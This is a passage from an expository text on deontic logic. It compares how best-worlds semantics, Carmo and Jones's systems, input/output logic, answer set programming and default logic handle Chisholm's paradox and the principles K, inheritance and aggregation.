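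The condition p excludes worlds where p is false, even if they are better, so a conditional obligation can depend on worlds that standard deontic logic (SDL) leaves out.

Let g again be "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". We can rank the four possible worlds like this:

1. Jones goes and tells them.
2. Jones stays at home and tells them nothing.
3. Jones goes without telling them.
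4. Jones stays at home but tells them he is coming.

Chisholm's sentences become O(g|⊤), O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. The best world overall is the first, where Jones goes, so O(g|⊤) is true. It is also the best of the worlds where he goes, and he tells his neighbours there, so O(t|g) is true. The best world where he stays at home is the second, where he tells them nothing, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. ¬g is also true if the second world is the actual one, so the four sentences are consistent.

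They are also independent, because we can make any one of them false without affecting the others:

- If the first world is the actual one, ¬g is false.
- If we move the second world to the top of the ranking, O(g|⊤) is false.
- If we move the third world to the top, O(t|g) is false.
- If we move the fourth world up to second place, O(¬t|¬g) is false.

Both conditional sentences now have the same form, too. None of the translations into SDL managed all of this.

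In Forrester's murder case, the best worlds contain no murder, and the best worlds with a murder contain a gentle one. So Smith ought not to murder Jones, and given that he does, he ought to do it gently. It doesn't follow that he ought to murder Jones, even though inheritance still holds.

### K under one condition

If we hold the condition r fixed, and there are best r-worlds, conditional obligation obeys the same principles as obligation in SDL. Suppose O(p→q|r) and O(p|r) are true. Then p→q and p are both true at all the best r-worlds, so q is too, and O(q|r) is true. Inheritance, aggregation and O(⊤|r) hold for the same reason. The no-conflict axiom holds whenever there are any best r-worlds.

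So this solution to Chisholm's paradox keeps K and the other principles for O but changes the translation of "if". It still follows that you ought to deliver Tom's letter and that Smith ought to perform alternative service. Ross's paradox also remains, because if you ought to post a letter given that it has a stamp, then you ought to post it or burn it given that it has a stamp.

One new oddity is that O(p|p) is always true, because p is true at all the best p-worlds. For example, given that someone has robbed Smith, it follows that someone ought to have robbed Smith. A defender can say that this is as harmless as O⊤, since the robbery is settled once we take it as given. The defence seems fair, but it means that O(q|p) does not always express an obligation that arises from p.

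K also gives us deontic detachment, the inference from "Jones ought to go" and "given that he goes, he ought to tell them" to "he ought to tell them":

1. O(t|g), a premise.
2. O(g→t|⊤), from 1, because a world that is among the best of all is also among the best where Jones goes, if he goes there.
3. O(g|⊤), a premise.
4. O(t|⊤), from 2 and 3 by K.

This is a sensible result for Jones. For rules with exceptions, the same steps give a much worse one. In an example from Horty, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. Let f be "you eat with your fingers" and a "you are served asparagus":

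1. O(f|a), a premise.
2. O(a→f|⊤), from 1 as before.
3. O(¬f→¬a|⊤), from 2 by replacement of equivalents.
4. O(¬f|⊤), a premise.
5. O(¬a|⊤), from 3 and 4 by K.

So you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception, because asparagus becomes forbidden merely by being an exception.

Replacing K with inheritance and aggregation wouldn't help, since together they yield the same conclusion. The difficulty arises on any semantics where Op means that p is true at every world in some set. If being served asparagus isn't forbidden, the set must contain a world where you are served it, and if eating with your fingers is forbidden, you don't use your fingers there. The supposedly acceptable worlds then include one where you break the rule about asparagus. One could say that the general rule was never meant to cover asparagus and write it as O(¬f|¬a), but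 then whoever states a rule has to list all its exceptions.

In Horty's example, you also ought to put your napkin on your lap, and this duty should still hold when you are served asparagus. On the best-worlds rule it may not, because O(n|⊤) does not imply O(n|a). The best asparagus-worlds might be ones where your napkin is on the table. We can't allow every condition to be strengthened in this way, or Jones's duty to go would become a duty to go given that he doesn't. But Parent points out that conditional duties would be useless as guides if they lapsed whenever an irrelevant fact was added.

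Parent's solution allows us to strengthen conditions by default and withdraw the conclusion if a more specific duty overrides it. It ranks worlds by how good they are and by how normal they are. In the goodness ranking, a general duty doesn't count as violated at a world where you comply with a more specific duty that overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers is exactly as good as eating soup without them. The normality ranking is needed because the best worlds now include some where you eat with your fingers, so the general duty would disappear if we used goodness alone.

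Parent also distinguishes exceptions to a duty from violations of it. A specific duty overrides a general one only if the specific duty's condition is compatible with fulfilling the general duty. You can be served asparagus and not eat with your fingers, so the asparagus rule can override the general rule. Smith can't murder Jones and refrain from murdering him, so the duty to murder gently doesn't override the ban on murder.

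### Two kinds of detachment

The main drawback of the best-worlds rule is that it invalidates factual detachment, the inference from O(q|p) and p to Oq. Jones is not going, and if he isn't going, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is, so it seems that he ought not to tell them. But O(¬t|⊤) is false in the ranking above, because he tells them in the best world. Deontic detachment gives O(t|⊤), so the only unconditional duty we can derive about telling is to tell them, which would mislead them.

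We can't just add factual detachment as a further rule. It would give O(¬t|⊤) alongside O(t|⊤), and the no-conflict axiom would make Chisholm's sentences inconsistent all over again. In fact, factual detachment causes trouble even without a rule about telling:

1. ¬g, a premise.
2. O(¬g|¬g), which is always true on the best-worlds rule.
3. O(¬g|⊤), from 1 and 2 by factual detachment.

If Jones stayed at home, he would have a duty to stay at home. Whatever happened would be obligatory, and since duties can't conflict, nobody would ever break one.

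Some philosophers keep factual detachment and give up deontic detachment. They read "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" as the counterfactual "if he were to go, it would be the case that he ought to tell them." Peter Mott proposed a solution of this kind in 1973. From the counterfactual about staying at home and the fact that Jones stays at home, it follows that he ought not to tell. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, Jones still has a duty to go, and aggregation combines the two duties into a duty to go without telling. The contradiction also returns if we put O outside the counterfactual about going, because a counterfactual implies the corresponding material conditional, and we can then apply K.

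Judith Decew took a more cautious view in 1981, arguing that factual detachment requires p to be settled, not merely true. This separates the duties in time, as in the example of the broken promise, and has the same weakness, since it gives Jones no useful guidance if he must decide about the phone call at noon and could still leave the house at one.

### Carmo and Jones

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who use separate operators for actual and ideal duties, addressed this problem in a series of systems between 1997 and 2022. They distinguish between what is fixed given what people have decided to do and what would be fixed whatever they decided. In the example, if Jones has decided to stay at home, his absence is fixed in the first, weaker sense, although he could change his mind. Being fixed in this sense is enough for a restricted form of factual detachment. If q is obligatory given p, p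 is fixed in the weaker sense, and both q and ¬q are still open, then q is *actually* obligatory. So Jones actually ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

This gives an answer at noon, but the answer may be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it makes duties too easy to escape. If only actual duties should guide us, then once someone decides not to help a friend, a duty to help should no longer guide him, only a duty to apologise.

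The semantics behind the system is a neighbourhood model with a separate list for each context, where a context is a set of worlds that are still open. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, collects the conditions that Carmo and Jones imposed on these lists in their various papers. The important ones are:

- (a) No contradiction is obligatory in any context.
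- (b) Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters.
- (c) If two propositions are obligatory in a context and can both be true there, so is their conjunction.
- (d) If q is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory either to be outside the narrower one or to make q true.
- (e) A duty remains in any narrower context where one can still fulfil it.
- (f) Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them.

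K isn't on the list, but a limited form of it follows from (b), (c), (e) and (f). Suppose that with all four worlds open, Jones ought to go (g), and he ought not to go without telling (g→t):

1. He ought to go and tell, by (c).
2. Set aside the world where he tells them but stays at home. The duty to go and tell remains, by (e). In this context he tells them only if he goes, so he ought to tell, by (b).
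3. Now restore that world and set aside the one where he stays at home in silence. The duty not to go without telling remains, by (e). In this context it comes to the same thing as telling, so he ought to tell, by (b).
4. He ought to tell with all four worlds open, by (f).

The argument works for any p and q that can both be true in the context. It doesn't need full inheritance, which can fail without (d). For example, suppose there is a duty to bring about exactly the world where Jones goes and tells whenever that world is open, and no other duty in any context. All the conditions except (d) then hold. When that world is open, Jones ought to go and tell, but it is not the case that he ought to go. K holds in this model, and Ross's inference fails.

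But (b), (e) and (f) have other consequences that make this combination less attractive. Kjos-Hanssen considers a student, James, whose grade could be A, B, C or D. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. By (b), it ought to be A or C in both cases, so by (f) it ought to be A or C overall. This is tolerable, since James can comply by getting an A. But by (e) the duty remains when an A is out of reach, and he can then fulfil it only by getting a C. So if James can't get an A, he ought to get a C rather than a B.

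The best-worlds rule avoids this because it does not have (e). The best of the four outcomes is an A, so the grade ought to be A or C. Once an A is impossible, the best outcome is a B, so the duty to make the grade A or C no longer holds.

Chisholm's own example has the same problem. Given that Jones goes, he ought to tell, and given that he stays at home, he ought not to. By (b) and (f), he ought either to go and tell or to do neither. If the phones are dead, he can't tell anyone, so by (e) he ought to do neither, which means staying at home. But he can still go, so by (e) his original duty to go also remains. His duties now conflict, though nothing in Chisholm's story suggests a conflict. Perhaps he should go without telling anyone, or perhaps he should stay at home, but it is hard to believe that Chisholm's sentences imply both.

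Adding (d) makes matters worse. Kjos-Hanssen proves that with (a), (b), (d) and (e), breaking any duty makes everything that is still possible obligatory. For Jones the proof goes like this:

1. He ought to go, with all four worlds open.
2. He still ought to go if we set aside the world where he stays at home but says he is coming, by (e).
3. He ought to go or say he is coming, with all four worlds open, by (d).
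4. Given that he stays at home, he ought to say he is coming, by (e) and (b).

A similar proof shows that, given that he stays at home, he ought not to say so. Line 3 is Ross's formula, and the same method derives inheritance in general from (d) and (e). Line 4 is the step Danielsson used to get from "post the letter or burn it" to "burn the letter". Ross's formula is often defended as harmless, but only because nothing like (e) is available to exploit it.

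Carmo and Jones's 1997 system also had a stronger version of (c), which aggregates two duties even when nobody can fulfil both. Kjos-Hanssen classifies all the finite models of this system, and has checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean. Some models have no duties, some have only duties that nobody can break, and the rest have a single forbidden world, which the only real duty is to avoid. Chisholm's story has two worlds where Jones fails to go, so in this system he can't have a duty to go when all four worlds are open.

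### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It starts from the idea that rules are neither true nor false. A rule is a pair (p, q), which tells us to derive the duty q when p is given. The simplest version works in three steps:

- Take the facts and everything that follows from them.
- For every rule (p, q) with p among these, collect q.
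- Add everything that follows from the collected sentences.

Facts are the input and duties are the output. Because the two are separate, a fact never becomes a duty merely by being true, which is what happened when we combined O(p|p) with factual detachment.

Chisholm's rules are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), and the fact is ¬g. The first and third rules apply, so the output contains g (Jones goes) and ¬t (he doesn't tell). The last step combines them into a duty to go without telling, the same strange result that aggregation gave in SDL. A stronger version of the logic feeds outputs back in as inputs, which allows deontic detachment. The duty to go then triggers the rule (g, t), so the output contains both t and ¬t, from which everything follows.

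In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints to deal with this. We drop just enough rules to make the output consistent with the facts. Jones isn't going, so we have to drop (⊤, g), and the remaining rules imply only that he ought not to tell. If we start with no facts, we can keep all three rules, and the output is that he ought to go and tell. This handles the two detachments more cleanly than the other approaches do, since each applies to a different input. However, Jones's duty to go doesn't appear in the output for ¬g, so to find out whether he has done wrong we have to compare his conduct with the output for no facts.

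K, inheritance and aggregation hold for the duties that come from one input and one consistent choice of rules, because the last step adds all their logical consequences. Ross's formula therefore holds again. But the last step is optional, and some versions of the logic leave out inheritance. Suppose we keep only aggregation and replacement of equivalents. The unconditional rules that you visit Tom and that you don't visit him without delivering the letter then give a duty to visit and deliver, but no longer a duty to deliver, so K fails along with inheritance.

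Writing the second instruction as a conditional rule seems to avoid this loss. The duty to visit Tom then triggers the rule "if you visit, deliver the letter", and K isn't needed. But in a version that Parent and van der Torre proposed in 2014, this step yields only the joint duty to visit and deliver, not a separate duty to deliver, because the later duty may make sense only together with the earlier one. Someone who ought to sing, and ought to dance if he sings, ought to sing and dance, but perhaps he shouldn't dance without singing. Similarly, Sven Ove Hansson's conference guest ought to come and give notice, but perhaps shouldn't give notice without coming.

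### Answer sets and defaults

In answer set programming, one writes rules and constraints, and a computer finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) treat duties as constraints on these sets, which represent acceptable worlds. Jones's duty to go rules out every set in which he doesn't go. They prove that K, necessitation and the no-conflict axiom hold under this reading, so inheritance and aggregation do too. "It ought to be that if p, then q" and "if p, it ought to be that q" become the same constraint, which rules out sets containing p but not q.

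Their solution to Chisholm's paradox adds an exception to the first duty, so that Jones must go unless it is established that he doesn't. If we add the fact that he stays at home, the program drops the duty to go and accepts only the set where he stays at home and doesn't tell. K remains valid, but it no longer yields a duty to tell, because the duty to go was one of the premises it needed.

This is hard to accept as an account of the duty to go. If we remove the fact about Jones and run the program over all the possibilities, it accepts two sets, one where he goes and tells and one where he does neither. Nothing in the program marks the second as worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about a logic by Daniel Bonevac in which factual detachment takes precedence over deontic detachment. It argues that a duty someone breaks is violated, not cancelled, and that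 a good logic should be able to express the difference. Gupta and colleagues use the same escape clause for the rule against eating with your fingers, where being served asparagus does cancel the duty. Their program therefore treats Jones's neglect of his neighbours the same way as a guest's eating asparagus with their fingers.

Ross's paradox also remains. Gupta and colleagues write "if you mail the letter, you post it or burn it" as two rules: mailing the letter implies posting it, and mailing the letter implies burning it. They rightly reject the second rule as baseless, but Ross's argument does not use it. Every set that contains "you post the letter" satisfies "you post it or burn it", and by their own theorem the disjunction is obligatory.

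Default logic, which allows rules of the form "if p, then q, unless r", can separate the two cases. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, each rule for a duty lists its exceptions. Suppose there ought to be no fence around your house, but if there is a fence it ought to be white, and if you have a dog there ought to be a white fence. Having a dog is listed as an exception to the prohibition, but having a fence is not. So the dog cancels the prohibition, and a fence without a dog violates it. A rule can depend on a fact, on another duty, or on both. For example, a driver has to pay a fine if he double-parks *and* ought not to have done so.

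In this system's Chisholm example, a manager ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it, and if she doesn't, she ought not to. Each derivation records the facts and duties it relies on, and it counts as a proof only if the record meets certain conditions, one of which is that duties be consistent with the assumed facts. We can prove that the manager ought to review the budget when we assume no facts, and that she ought not to submit it when we assume that she doesn't review it. We can't combine these into a duty to review the budget and not submit it, because that duty would be inconsistent with the assumed fact. Aggregation thus fails between duties that rest on different assumptions, which removes the odd joint duty that was a problem for the simplest input/output logic.

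One of the extra rules the system permits reverses inheritance. For example, if you ought not to pollute, and you don't pollute if you cycle, the rule lets us derive that you ought to cycle. It applies only when the means is linked to the end by fact rather than by logic alone. A duty to post a letter therefore doesn't become a duty to post it and burn down the house, since doing both logically entails posting it. But walking doesn't pollute either, so we can also derive a duty to walk. The rule seems better suited to finding ways of fulfilling a duty than to deriving new ones.

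The table shows what survives of the three principles in each approach.

| Approach | K | Inheritance | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worlds | under one condition | under one condition | under one condition |
| Carmo and Jones | in one context, if p and q can both be true there | only with condition (d) | in one context, for compatible duties |
| Input/output logic | for one input and one choice of rules, but not in versions without inheritance | optional | for one input and one choice of rules |
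| Answer sets | for duties that the program hasn't dropped | for duties that the program hasn't dropped | for duties that the program hasn't dropped |
| Default logic | within one extension | yes | within one extension |

An extension, in the last row, is the set of sentences we get by applying as many rules as we consistently can and adding all the logical consequences. A sentence counts as obligatory if it belongs to at least one extension. Conflicting rules produce several extensions, and K can fail when its premises come from different ones. Your promises to meet Jones and not to meet him produce one extension in which you meet him and another in which you don't. The second also contains "if you meet Jones, you burn Tom's letter", because the conditional is true when you don't meet him. Meeting Jones and this conditional are therefore both obligatory, so K would imply a duty to burn the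 letter, but burning it belongs to neither extension.

Smith's duty to fight or serve and his duty not to fight belong to the same extension, so he ought to perform alternative service. Your duties about Tom belong to both extensions produced by your promises, so you ought to deliver his letter. Johnson has a duty to donate to charity but none to perform alternative service, because an extension keeps or drops each rule as a whole. Van der Torre and Tan's two-phase logic gives the same result for Johnson.
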